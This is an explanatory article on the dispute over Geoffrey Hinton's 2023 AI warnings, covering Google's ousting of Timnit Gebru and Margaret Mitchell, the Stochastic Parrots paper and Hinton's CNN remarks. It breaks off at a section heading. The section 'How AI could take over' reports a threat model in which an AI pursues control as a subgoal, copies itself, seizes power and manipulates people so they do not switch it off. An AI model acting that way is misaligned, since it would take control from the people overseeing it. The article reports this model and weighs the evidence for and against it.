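# Ethics researchers' criticism of Geoffrey Hinton's AI warnings after he left Google in 2023

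## Google's Ethical AI team and the departures of Gebru and Mitchell, 2017 to 2021

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies most AI today. In May 2023 he left Google and warned that AI could become smarter than people and take control. Some of the sharpest replies came from ethics researchers. They study both who holds power over AI systems and the harm those systems do to people now, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploited labour. They accused Hinton of staying silent when Google forced out two fellow researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. They also said that he ranked the harms of AI wrongly, and that the world believed him after disregarding women who had warned earlier.

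The grievance dates from 2017 to 2021. In that time Google built up its Ethical AI research team, then parted with both of the team's leaders within three months of each other, after a dispute over a paper about the technology behind today's chatbots.

### Hinton, Gebru, Mitchell and Whittaker

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called parameters, until the network gives the right outputs. Hinton worked on neural networks for decades while most of the field favoured other methods. In 2012 he and two of his students at the University of Toronto won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Google bought their small company in 2013, and Hinton began working at Google part-time. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Journalists often call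 him the "godfather of AI".

Gebru came to the same technology a generation later. Her family is Eritrean, and she left Addis Ababa as a teenager after war broke out between Ethiopia and Eritrea in 1998, as Simonite (2021) recounts in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, a magazine history of the affair. She reached the United States as a refugee, studied electrical engineering at Stanford and designed audio circuits at Apple. For her doctorate, she and her collaborators trained a network to recognise the make and model of cars in Google Street View. It found 22 million cars in photographs of 200 American cities, which she used to estimate who lived in each neighbourhood. Pickup trucks were associated with more white residents and Buicks with more Black residents. The work could have led to a well-paid industry job, but it made her uneasy because she had matched the cars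 against crime data that might reflect biased policing. At the field's main conference in 2016, she counted six Black people among some 8,500 attendees. She co-founded Black in AI, a group for Black researchers, and in 2017 joined a Microsoft research group that studied fairness.

Mitchell had also been at Microsoft, where she worked on an app that describes the world aloud to blind people. She specialized in software that produces language from images. One of her systems described a pale-skinned figure as a "person" and a dark-skinned one as a "Black person". Another captioned a burning oil depot "great view". She moved to Google in 2016 to work on such failures full-time.

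Meredith Whittaker led Google's Open Research project and co-founded the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University. She helped organise the 2018 walkout by thousands of Google employees over the company's handling of sexual harassment. In emails that the AI Now Institute quotes, Whittaker said managers had told her she would have to give up her work on AI ethics and her role at the institute to stay at Google. She left in 2019, after also clashing with Google over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract. She has since become president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal.

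### Present harms and AI takeover

In the later dispute, ethics researchers point to present harms, the damage that AI systems already in use do. Hinton's greatest fear is AI takeover, in which systems more intelligent than people escape human control. He regards this as an existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or whole future. The evidence for the two warnings differs because anyone with access to a product can test it for discrimination, while forecasting takeover requires reasoning from today's systems to ones nobody has built.

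Gebru had taken a position on this well before she met Google's managers. After the 2016 conference, she wrote on Facebook, "I'm not worried about machines taking over the world." She was worried about groupthink, insularity and arrogance among the people building AI, and about a technology that would benefit a few and harm a great many.

The study that made her name is a good example of the first kind of warning. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had noticed that some face-detection software worked worse on Black people than on white people. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that look at a photograph of a face and label it male or female. Existing collections of test photographs were no use for the purpose, since lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of another.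 The two researchers therefore assembled their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they chose for the high share of women in their parliaments and for the range of skin tones. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Types I to III counted as lighter, IV to VI as darker. These were the error rates:

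| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The last column shows why nobody had noticed the disparity. A company could truthfully advertise accuracy of about 90% while its product misclassified a third of darker-skinned women. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the sample but well over half of each product's errors.

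The two error rates usually quoted together, 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, are the worst results for each group and come from different companies, IBM and Face++. The widest gap within a single product was IBM's, at 34.4 percentage points. Buolamwini and Gebru tested only gender classification, though press reports tend to describe the study as a test of facial recognition, meaning the identification of a particular person. They left identification to future work. To check whether poorer photographs of Africans explained the results, they looked at the South African portraits, which were of good quality and showed people of many skin types. Every product still did worst on darker-skinned women. They did not attribute the errors to skin tone alone, since face shape or hairstyle could vary along with it.

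IBM and Microsoft responded with contrite statements. Gebru was working for Microsoft at the time and had given her bosses little notice that it was among the companies she tested. According to Simonite, a product manager questioned her about it, but nothing more happened; the lab put a newspaper report of the study on its homepage.

### The team inside Google

Mitchell found Google more hesitant. Managers had held up the company's first paper on fairness in machine learning for months while they debated whether Google should publicly discuss discriminatory software. Mitchell had to go through rounds of meetings with lawyers over her own first paper there, on detecting smiles equally well across races and genders. In late 2017 she formed a small team for "ethical AI research", and the next year she invited Gebru to co-lead it. Gebru joined in September 2018, although friends had warned her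 that Google was hostile to women and people of colour.

The Ethical AI team grew to about a dozen people, including social scientists. Its main job was research, but Mitchell wanted it to change products as well, and sometimes it did. After a team member quietly raised the problem, engineers changed a Gmail feature that suggested "he" whenever a message mentioned an engineer. The team devised Model Cards, short documents that describe where an algorithm works well and where it is likely to fail, and Google's cloud division adopted them. The team also helped persuade Google to limit its face-recognition service to public figures and offer it only to vetted media customers, while Microsoft and Amazon sold theirs for almost any use.

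Relations with management were poor for most of this time. Two months after arriving, Gebru joined the 2018 walkout and wrote to an internal mailing list about "toxic men" and the lack of women in senior positions. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, called her in to discuss it. In 2019 she, Mitchell and two others circulated a document on the treatment of women in the research division. Some colleagues found Gebru hard to work with. One told Simonite that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm" and that people avoided certain technical subjects with her for fear of an argument about race and gender. This colleague gave an example from the summer of 2020. A man had posted an enthusiastic note about a new text-generating system, Gebru replied with a warning that such systems can produce racist and sexist language, and the others carried on as though she had not written. She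 accused them of ignoring her, and a heated quarrel followed. Gebru does not deny that it was heated, but says it forced people to pay attention to what women at Google were experiencing.

### The Stochastic Parrots paper

That quarrel was about large language models, neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word. During training, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word in a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts its parameters slightly to make that word more probable. After enough repetitions, it can write fluent text by predicting one word after another. BERT, which Google brought into its search engine in 2019, is a variant that predicts a missing word from the words on both sides. Kahn (2020) explains in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher may have come down to this* that such models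 also pick up other abilities, such as answering questions and summarising, for which programmers once had to build separate systems.

In September 2020 Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of large language models without inviting anyone from their team. That month Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had published anything on the models' ethical problems. Bender had not, and the two decided to write something together. They and their colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?* (the Stochastic Parrots paper) in 2021. It reviews existing research and contains no new experiments. It argues that developers were racing to build bigger models without first considering the risks.

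The paper's argument begins with the size of language models. BERT had 340 million parameters and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. Switch-C, which Google researchers presented in 2021, had 1.57 trillion parameters and was trained on 745 gigabytes. Bender and colleagues argued that this kind of growth does serious environmental harm, and that the harm falls on the wrong people. They cited an estimate that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about five tonnes a year for an average person. They asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives or flooded parts of Sudan to bear the consequences of English-language models that would never serve them. The 284-tonne estimate is for a procedure that searches through many possible network designs. The paper also gives a far lower estimate for training BERT once, about the same as the emissions from a flight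 across the United States.

Bender and colleagues argued that a huge collection of text does not necessarily represent everybody. The text for GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, came from web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Women and girls made up at most 15% of Wikipedia's contributors. Filtering can worsen the imbalance. One widely used collection excludes every page that contains any of about 400 listed words, mostly sexual ones, which removes pornography but also pages that gay and transgender people write for one another. A model trained on the remaining text will repeat the stereotypes in it, and the model's output may become training text for the next model.

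Bender and colleagues argued that auditing a finished model does not solve this. Researchers usually measure abusive output with software that has its own biases. One popular tool, for example, gave higher toxicity scores to sentences that merely mentioned marginalised groups. An auditor also has to know in advance which groups to check for, and most audits start from the categories in American discrimination law. Bender and colleagues recommended budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much text as a project can document.

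"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" takes its title from its claim that a language model stitches together sequences of words according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by probability). The paper argued that readers supply the meaning themselves and so take the output for the considered words of someone who will answer for them. It warned that people would trust or misuse fluent text. Its examples included a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them", and a study in which GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, wrote in the voice of a conspiracy theorist and could have filled an extremist message board. If the paper was right about meaning, making a model bigger would improve its mimicry without bringing it closer to being a mind that might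 escape human control.

According to the paper's acknowledgments, seven people wrote it and their employer required some of them to take their names off. The published version lists four: Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major, who was Bender's student, and "Shmargaret Shmitchell", whose affiliation is "The Aether". Kahn counted six authors, five at Google and one at the University of Washington, and MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* also referred to six collaborators. Bender (2021) later named all seven in the slides for a talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*: herself, Gebru, McMillan-Major, Mitchell, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. Five of the seven worked at Google. The published paper thanks Prabhakaran, Díaz and Hutchinson for their comments.

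### Gebru's exit, November and December 2020

Google's managers knew about the project early. Gebru told Dean about the draft in October, and he replied that it was not his area but he would learn from reading it. She sent the paper for internal review on 7 October, and according to Vice, Google approved it the next day. She then submitted it to a conference on fairness and technology.

On Thursday 19 November, Gebru received an unexplained calendar invitation to a meeting about two and a half hours later. At the meeting, Megan Kacholia, a vice-president who supervised Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, told her that product leaders and others had found the paper unacceptable. Gebru had until 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving, to withdraw it or remove the names of its Google authors. Kacholia did not say who had objected.

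Bengio then received a document listing the paper's faults, with instructions to read it to Gebru but not send it to her, and he read it to her on Thanksgiving Day. According to Gebru's memory and notes, it included no requests for particular changes. The criticisms were that the paper treated its subjects "casually" and was too bleak, and that Google had designed all its own uses of language models to avoid the problems described. She spent the rest of the holiday writing a six-page reply asking how she might revise the paper, and sent it on Friday 27 November. On Monday the 30th, Kacholia answered by asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or taken the names off it.

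On Tuesday 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In the first, she told Kacholia she would remove her own name from the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for the future. Otherwise she would leave, after taking time to make sure her team could cope. The second email went to Google Brain Women and Allies, a mailing list in the company's main AI laboratory. Platformer published it in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Gebru told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody in charge was accountable for the results. She wrote that her part of the company had hired about 14% women that year, while Bengio had hired 39% and had nothing to gain by it. Without naming the paper, she described the order to retract it as silencing "marginalized voices", and she suggested looking for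 outside pressure, for instance from Congress.

The next evening, one of Gebru's staff messaged her to ask whether she had resigned. Gebru found Kacholia's reply in her private inbox. Kacholia wrote that Google would not meet the conditions and that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects", because parts of Gebru's message to the mailing list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. The company had already cut off Gebru's work account.

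Gebru announced on Twitter that Dean had fired her. Dean wrote to his staff on 3 December that she had threatened to leave unless Google met her demands, and that "we accept and respect her decision to resign". Gebru replied in a tweet, quoted by Information Age, "I hadn't resigned". She had set conditions and expected to discuss them after her holiday. Google has maintained that she resigned.

The two accounts agree on nearly all the facts. Gebru wrote that she would leave if Google refused her conditions, so the company did not invent the resignation. But she proposed to leave later, on a date still to be agreed, and Google ended her employment at once, giving an unrelated email as its reason. Most people would call it firing when an employer sets the date and cites misconduct.

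### Dean's objections and the other explanations

One of Dean's two complaints about the paper was that Gebru had shared it one day before the deadline, when the rules required two weeks. Google Walkout for Real Change, the employ group behind the 2018 protest, responded with data on the company's internal reviews. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote on Twitter that reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review".

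Dean's second complaint was that the paper "ignored too much relevant research". He said it described the environmental cost of large models without the later work that made them more efficient, and their biases without recent work on reducing them. Simonite reports that Dean repeated his point about the paper's third section so often that colleagues joked about carving it on his tombstone. The draft had 128 references. MIT Technology Review, which obtained a copy, found that it did mention research on smaller and cheaper models and on measuring bias, and argued that these efforts had not gone far enough, so "ignored" was too strong. Dean might fairly have said that the paper gave such work too little weight, but authors usually settle such a complaint by adding a few citations, and Bender said she was open to suggestions. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

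Many people inside and outside Google suspected a commercial motive. Google researchers had invented the Transformer, the type of network all these models use. BERT helped to power the search engine, and Google's cloud business earned money when customers trained their own models. One employee told Simonite that research met more resistance the closer it came to search and advertising. Against this theory, Kahn points out that OpenAI's own paper on GPT-3 had a substantial section on bias and energy use, though GPT-3 was then the only product OpenAI sold. What Bender and Gebru had written was also already well known. The linguists' blog Language Log, in its post *Stochastic parrots*, called the published version so bland that it was hard to see why Google had minded, and noted that Simonite seemed to rely mainly on Gebru's and Mitchell's side of the story.

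Others attributed the affair to a turf war with rival Google teams working on responsible AI, or to management's exhaustion with Gebru. Google's explanation for the secrecy points towards exhaustion with Gebru. The company said managers told her so little because they feared she would spread their comments around the company. Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop the paper, or why. Gebru did not claim to know either. "I don't think the end result was just about this paper," she told MIT Technology Review in an interview on 14 December.

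### The protest

By the morning of Friday 4 December, more than 1,400 people, nearly 600 of them Google employees, had signed an open letter supporting Gebru (Kahn, 2020). They alleged "unprecedented research censorship" and called on Google to commit to research integrity. By 15 December, over 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 people from universities, industry and civil society had signed. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had by then promised to investigate.

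The remaining members of the Ethical AI team went further than the petition in a mid-December letter to the company's leadership, asking for an apology, Gebru's return, and Kacholia's removal from their chain of command. "We have lost trust in her as a leader," they wrote, according to Fortune (2020). Alex Hanna, a sociologist on the team, had already objected publicly under her own name. DatacenterDynamics quotes her as calling it "incredibly wild" to learn from a vice-president that her boss had resigned when her boss had not.

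Some senior people protested too. David Baker, a director who had spent 16 years at the company, resigned publicly over its treatment of Gebru. Nicholas Carlini, a well-known researcher on the security of machine learning, stayed but sent colleagues a long email about another paper on language models. Company lawyers had cut the paper's references to Google's own technology and toned down the problems it reported. Carlini compared this to "Big Brother stepping in". Bengio, who had managed hundreds of researchers, was "horrified by the whole thing", said Gebru, who credited him with shielding her until then. He left for Apple in 2021 after 14 years at Google. Simonite does not name Hinton, who also worked in Google's AI research at the time, among the protesters.

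Nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Pichai to question his commitment to preventing harm from AI. The conference that published the paper removed Google from its list of sponsors. Luke Stark, a scholar of AI's social effects at Western University in Ontario, refused a $60,000 Google grant. When he applied for it, he had seen the Ethical AI team as proof that researchers employed by a company could do serious critical work.

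### Mitchell's dismissal

Mitchell, who was still at Google, defended Gebru. She published a document arguing that racism and sexism were behind Gebru's departure, and she wrote a script to search her own work email for notes she had kept on incidents of apparent discrimination. Google's security software detected this, and in January 2021 the company suspended her access. The newly formed Alphabet Workers Union, to which she belonged, said it was "concerned" that the suspension was retaliation.

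Google fired Mitchell on 19 February. Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, reports that the company said an investigation had found she broke its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of its networks. Mitchell's lawyers replied that Google had dismissed her after she raised "concerns of race and gender equity". These statements conflict less directly than the two accounts of Gebru's exit. Nobody disputes that Mitchell ran the script. An employee can break a data rule while gathering evidence of discrimination, and an employer can enforce that rule more readily against someone it considers a nuisance. The two sides disagree about what she took, which Google described only in general terms, and why the company chose to act on it.

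Google tried to close the matter the same week it fired Mitchell. On 18 February the company put all its responsible-AI groups, including the Ethical AI team, under Marian Croak, one of its most senior Black executives. Croak had earlier asked Gebru for a copy of the disputed paper. Fortune (2021) reported that Croak spoke of "dissension" in the field in a video about her appointment. On 19 February, the day Google fired Mitchell, Dean apologised to staff. He wrote that the company should have "handled this situation with more sensitivity", and he acknowledged what Gebru's exit had meant to women in technology and to Black people and other under-represented groups. He also announced that executives' performance reviews would now take account of progress on diversity, which was close to what Gebru had demanded in her email to the mailing list. Dean expressed regret for the manner of Gebru's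 departure but did not withdraw his criticism of the paper or the claim that she had resigned, and Google did not offer her the job back.

A spokesman told reporters that Google still had hundreds of people working on responsible AI, who had produced more than 200 publications in a year, according to BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*. Future papers on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers and product teams. In May 2021 Dean admitted that the affair had hurt the company's reputation among people who care about AI ethics, and soon afterwards Google announced that large language models would play a bigger part in its search engine and voice assistant. Whittaker, by then at New York University, saw the episode as a warning that Google would no longer tolerate critical researchers. Mitchell went to Hugging Face, a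 company that hosts openly available AI models. Gebru raised money for an institute independent of the industry, and in December 2021, a year after leaving Google, she opened the Distributed AI Research Institute.

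## Hinton's resignation and his CNN interview, May 2023

Hinton stayed at Google for two years after it dismissed Mitchell. In that time, large language models went from a research subject to a consumer product. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had 100 million users within two months, according to Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* (2023), a profile of Hinton. In March 2023, OpenAI announced a stronger model, GPT-4. Two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 27,000 people had signed it by early May, but Hinton had not. On 1 May, the New York Times reported that he had resigned from Google and now feared the technology he had helped to create.

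### His reasons for leaving

Cade Metz of the New York Times had interviewed Hinton at his house in Toronto the week before. Hinton said that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he had not. He worried that AI would eliminate jobs and produce so many fakes that people could no longer tell what was true. He also said it was hard to stop "bad actors from using it for bad things" (Prakash, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*).

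Metz presented Hinton as joining the critics who say that AI companies are racing toward danger, and many readers assumed that Hinton was attacking Google. Hinton objected on Twitter the same day, writing that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", not to criticise the company. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quoted his next sentence, "Google has acted very responsibly." A columnist for the IET, a British engineering institution, concluded that this was "not a Timnit Gebru/Margaret Mitchell re-run". Jeff Dean, who had announced Gebru's departure to his staff in 2020 and was now chief scientist, replied for Google that the company remained committed to "a responsible approach to AI".

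Hinton's age was another reason. "I'm 75, so it's time to retire," he said in the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*. On 9 May the television interviewer Hari Sreenivasan asked him what he could say now that he could not have said a few months before. "Not much, really," Hinton answered in PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023). He thought it dishonest to take a company's money and ignore its interests when talking to reporters, and after leaving he no longer had to consider them. He called the story that he had left because Google was doing bad things "more or less the opposite of the truth", and said his praise for Google would carry more weight now that he no longer worked there.

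Hinton was warning about the technology of a company he had just left, and unusually, he also defended the company. Gebru and Mitchell had accused Google of suppressing research and of discrimination. Hinton praised Google for developing AI responsibly and did not mention how it had treated them, but anyone who remembered the events of 2020 and 2021 could easily take his praise to cover both. The Daily Dot noted at once that he was far from the first to raise such warnings and had faced "far fewer consequences" than others.

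### Why he came to think digital intelligence was better

For about 50 years, Hinton had assumed that the way to improve computer intelligence was to make it more like the brain. He told Sreenivasan that three things had changed his mind.

The first was a Google language model called PaLM, which he tried a year or two before he resigned. He had long used jokes as a test of whether a machine understood anything, and he was "slightly shocked" to find that PaLM could explain why a joke was funny.

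The second was a comparison of sizes. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections, while a system like ChatGPT had only about a trillion. Yet Hinton estimated that the chatbot had thousands of times more common-sense knowledge than any person. He reasoned that a network holding that much more knowledge in a hundredth of the connections probably had a better way of getting information into them.

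The third came from his own research on energy use. The brain runs on about 12 watts, less than a light bulb, while by one estimate ChatGPT consumed a gigawatt-hour a day, enough for more than 30,000 homes. Hinton tried to build a more brain-like system that used less power. Toronto Life reports that it did, but that it performed worse, and that he concluded the wasteful digital method had an advantage he had overlooked.

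That advantage is the ability to share knowledge directly. Everything a neural network has learned is in its parameters, which are numbers. A company can run the same network on 10,000 computers and give each copy different data to learn from. Because the copies have identical connections, an adjustment that helps one also fits the others, so they can pool what they learn by exchanging the numbers. No two brains are wired the same way, so one person's connection strengths would be useless to another, and someone who has learned quantum mechanics has to explain it slowly, in sentences. Hinton estimated that the machines can share trillions of bits a second, compared with hundreds for people. He told the BBC to imagine 10,000 people who all automatically knew whatever any one of them had learnt. He also remarked that "we've got immortality, but it's not for us", since digital knowledge survives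 the machine it runs on and another computer can load the same numbers.

The point about sharing is the firmest of the three, because engineers do train large networks by running many copies at once and combining the results. The comparison of sizes is weaker evidence, because a chatbot trains on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, and its wide knowledge may come more from that quantity than from a better way of learning. Hinton argued that the human advantage in learning speed disappears when people are compared with a large language model, according to AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*. He also did not think that making things up counted against the models, since human memory does the same.

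Hinton also disagreed with "Stochastic Parrots" about what a language model is, though he did not mention the paper. "Stochastic Parrots" described language models as mimics, but Hinton told Sreenivasan, "I am very confident that they think." When Sreenivasan said that some people describe chatbots as a kind of autocomplete, Hinton agreed up to a point, but said that a really good autocomplete has to understand what people are saying. He gave an example of understanding without logic. If people have to choose between a world where all cats are female and all dogs male, and a world where it is the other way round, most find the first more natural, though both are biological nonsense. Hinton thought this was because the pattern of brain activity for "cat" is more like the one for "woman" than the one for "man", and that large models had intuitions of the same kind. The example is also a gender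 stereotype, and Bender, Gebru and their co-authors had warned that language models would absorb and repeat stereotypes.

### How AI could take over

A machine could be more intelligent than people and still follow their instructions. To argue that intelligent machines might take over, Hinton also had to explain why a machine would seek power and how it could gain it.

Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton, speaking at the EmTech Digital technology conference on 3 May, expected trouble to come from subgoals, the intermediate steps towards a goal. It could not come from instinct, because AI systems lack people's built-in drives to eat, find shelter and stay alive. But anyone who gives a machine a large task will want it to work out the steps itself. Hinton later compared this to a general who orders soldiers to defeat the other side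 without telling them when to pull each trigger. Experimental programs such as AutoGPT already did something similar in 2023, by linking a chatbot to other software and having it carry out a string of simple tasks.

More control helps with almost any goal, so a system that is good at choosing subgoals will tend to make control one of them. Writers on AI risk had made this argument for years under the name "instrumental convergence". In an MIT Technology Review interview excerpted in *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk* (Sotala, 2023), Hinton imagined robots that reroute all the electricity to their own chips or make more copies of themselves. The worst case he described to the BBC was that someone like Vladimir Putin might deliberately give robots the ability to set their own subgoals, and that the robots might then decide they needed more power.

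Hinton thought such a machine would talk people out of switching it off. It would have learned manipulation from its training text, which might include "all the novels that ever were and everything Machiavelli ever wrote". It would not need a body, because people could act for it. He said a good enough manipulator can invade a building in Washington without going there. He later asked Toronto Life's reporter to picture a world run by two-year-olds, where an adult could take charge by promising free candy.

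David Duvenaud, a colleague of Hinton's at the University of Toronto, described a slower route that requires no trickery. In his account, companies and countries that rely on machines to make decisions will outcompete those that do not, until people have lost most of their influence over their civilisation.

Neither of Hinton's steps is certain. Control may be useful for most goals, but that does not mean every system will pursue it regardless of its instructions. Hinton stated this step conditionally, saying that people would be in trouble "if these things get carried away". A system that has read about manipulation also may not be able to manipulate a wary person. In May 2023 Hinton offered no experiment to support either step.

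Hinton told Sreenivasan that the people building these systems should try "lots of little experiments" before anything got out of control, because philosophers could not settle the matter by speculating. This was one reason he looked to the companies for a solution. He estimated that 99% of the money went into developing AI and 1% into its dangers, and he wanted a more even split. He thought a pause was unrealistic, because the technology had too many good uses and China would carry on if America stopped. But he hoped that rival governments would cooperate to prevent an AI takeover, as they had cooperated to prevent nuclear war, because they would all lose.

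### The forecast and his doubts about it

Hinton told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away". When someone on Twitter asked for his new estimate, he replied on 3 May, "I now predict 5 to 20 years but without much confidence." In the same tweet he said he might be totally wrong about digital intelligence overtaking people, and that this uncertainty was a reason to worry now.

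Hinton's tone varied between interviews. "I have suddenly switched my views," he told MIT Technology Review, as quoted by Fortune (2023), adding that the systems were already very close to human intelligence and would far exceed it. He told Sreenivasan it would be foolish to be either optimistic or pessimistic. He compared prediction to looking into fog, where you can see clearly for about 100 yards and then nothing, and he put the wall of fog at about five years. Fortune reported that his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the letter calling for a pause, was "pretty much aligned" with his concerns but found him "kind of a pessimistic person". Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, tweeted that most AI researchers considered the end of civilisation by AI "baloney". Hinton replied that most people had once thought the earth was flat, and asked how Domingos would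 stop a much smarter machine from manipulating people into giving it control.

At least one of Hinton's earlier forecasts could be used to judge his warning. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, neural networks would read scans better than they did. In *Geoff Hinton Quits Google*, a 2023 discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI takeover, one commenter wrote that he had been mostly right about the technology and completely wrong about the jobs. Hinton conceded to Sreenivasan that progress on scans had been slightly slower than he expected. His warning about takeover depended on predicting both what networks would be able to do and what would follow from it, and someone can evidently foresee the first and still misjudge the second.

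At the end of May he signed a one-sentence public statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

### The exchange with Jake Tapper

CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper* (2023) interviewed Hinton for a few minutes on the afternoon of Tuesday 2 May. Tapper first asked how AI could kill people and whether to "pull the plug". Hinton talked about manipulation and said he had no solution.

Tapper then said that whistleblowers had been warning about AI for several years. He cited Timnit Gebru, "forced out of Google for voicing his concerns", and asked whether Hinton now wished he had stood behind such people more.

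Hinton first corrected Tapper, saying that Gebru is a woman, and Tapper apologised. Hinton did not dispute the rest of the description, including the words "forced out", although Google said Gebru had resigned.

"So, they were rather different concerns from mine," he went on. This was mostly true, as Gebru had dismissed the fear of a machine takeover in 2016. But the concerns overlapped. The Stochastic Parrots paper had warned about the misuse of fluent text, and Hinton was telling interviewers that week that fakes would make it impossible to know what was true. In any case, Tapper had asked about standing behind a colleague. Hinton could have thought Gebru's paper entirely mistaken and still objected to how Google handled it.

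He then said it is "easier to voice concerns if you leave the company first". He may have been explaining his own earlier silence or making a general remark about companies. The remark fitted his own case well, since he was past retirement age and left when he chose. Gebru had raised her concerns while she still worked at Google and lost her job within days.

Hinton's last sentence on the subject, which became famous, was that the whistleblowers' concerns "aren't as existentially serious as the idea of these things" becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. If he meant "existentially" in the technical sense of existential risk, he was saying little more than that biased software will not cause human extinction. A listener who did not know the term would more likely have understood him to mean that Gebru's concerns mattered less than his own.

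Hinton did not tell Tapper whether he wished he had done more, and he expressed no view on how Google had treated Gebru. His three remarks sound most like reasons for having stayed out of it, but that is an inference. Tapper did not ask again. He played a clip of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak on the criminal uses of AI, then moved on to regulation.

Hinton declined to say whether he should have supported the earlier whistleblowers, but within a few minutes he said he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle" on the danger of machines gaining control. Tapper also asked whether technology companies had too much money and power at stake to be part of the solution. Hinton answered that they were the most likely to see how to keep AI under control.

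### How others quoted and received the remark

CNN says its rush transcript may not be in its final form, and the text contains obvious errors. It has Hinton warning of AI "manipulating electrics", presumably elections, and turns "Timnit" into "Tim". One error changes Hinton's meaning. The transcript has him mentioning "a few examples" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, but Korn's written report for CNN, *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’*, has "very few examples", which Hinton's argument requires. The remark about Gebru's concerns has only a small grammatical error, "more intelligence than us".

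Korn's article for CNN left out the exchange about Gebru, so readers who had not watched the programme would not have known about it.

On LessWrong, Hinton's resignation was very welcome news, but the remark attracted little attention. The discussion of his departure began with the New York Times report, before the CNN interview, and nobody in it mentioned Gebru. One commenter called him the most "high profile and credible public voice on AI risk" and wanted people in the field to coordinate their messages with him. Kaj Sotala, a writer on the forum, published his collection of quotations on 4 May because some people doubted that Hinton was really worried about takeover, and he included the Gebru exchange. One reader saw an ellipsis after it and suspected that a cut had made Hinton sound more dismissive than he was. The reader checked the source, found nothing missing, and asked Sotala to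 move the ellipsis to a separate line. Other readers debated whether Hinton, who had talked of spending his time on Netflix, his children and his research, ought to do more about the danger, and one replied that he was 75 and owed nobody anything.

In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, an interview from the same week, the interviewer told Whittaker that Hinton had downplayed Gebru's concerns by saying "her ideas" were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Hinton had said "their concerns", meaning those of the whistleblowers in general, and had compared them with the prospect of a takeover. The paraphrase made him seem to be comparing Gebru's ideas with his own, but Hinton had ranked the dangers himself, and Whittaker objected to that ranking as well as to his silence at Google.

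## The charge that Hinton stayed silent at Google

Within days of Hinton's resignation, three people accused him of having stayed silent at Google. Whittaker and Mitchell said he had failed to stand by colleagues whom Google was punishing. Parmy Olson, a technology columnist at Bloomberg, said he had waited too long to warn the public about AI. The first charge could be true even if the second is not. By his own account, Hinton did not believe in 2020 that machines would soon overtake people, so he had no such warning to withhold, but he could at any time have defended a colleague's right to publish.

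### What the critics said in May 2023

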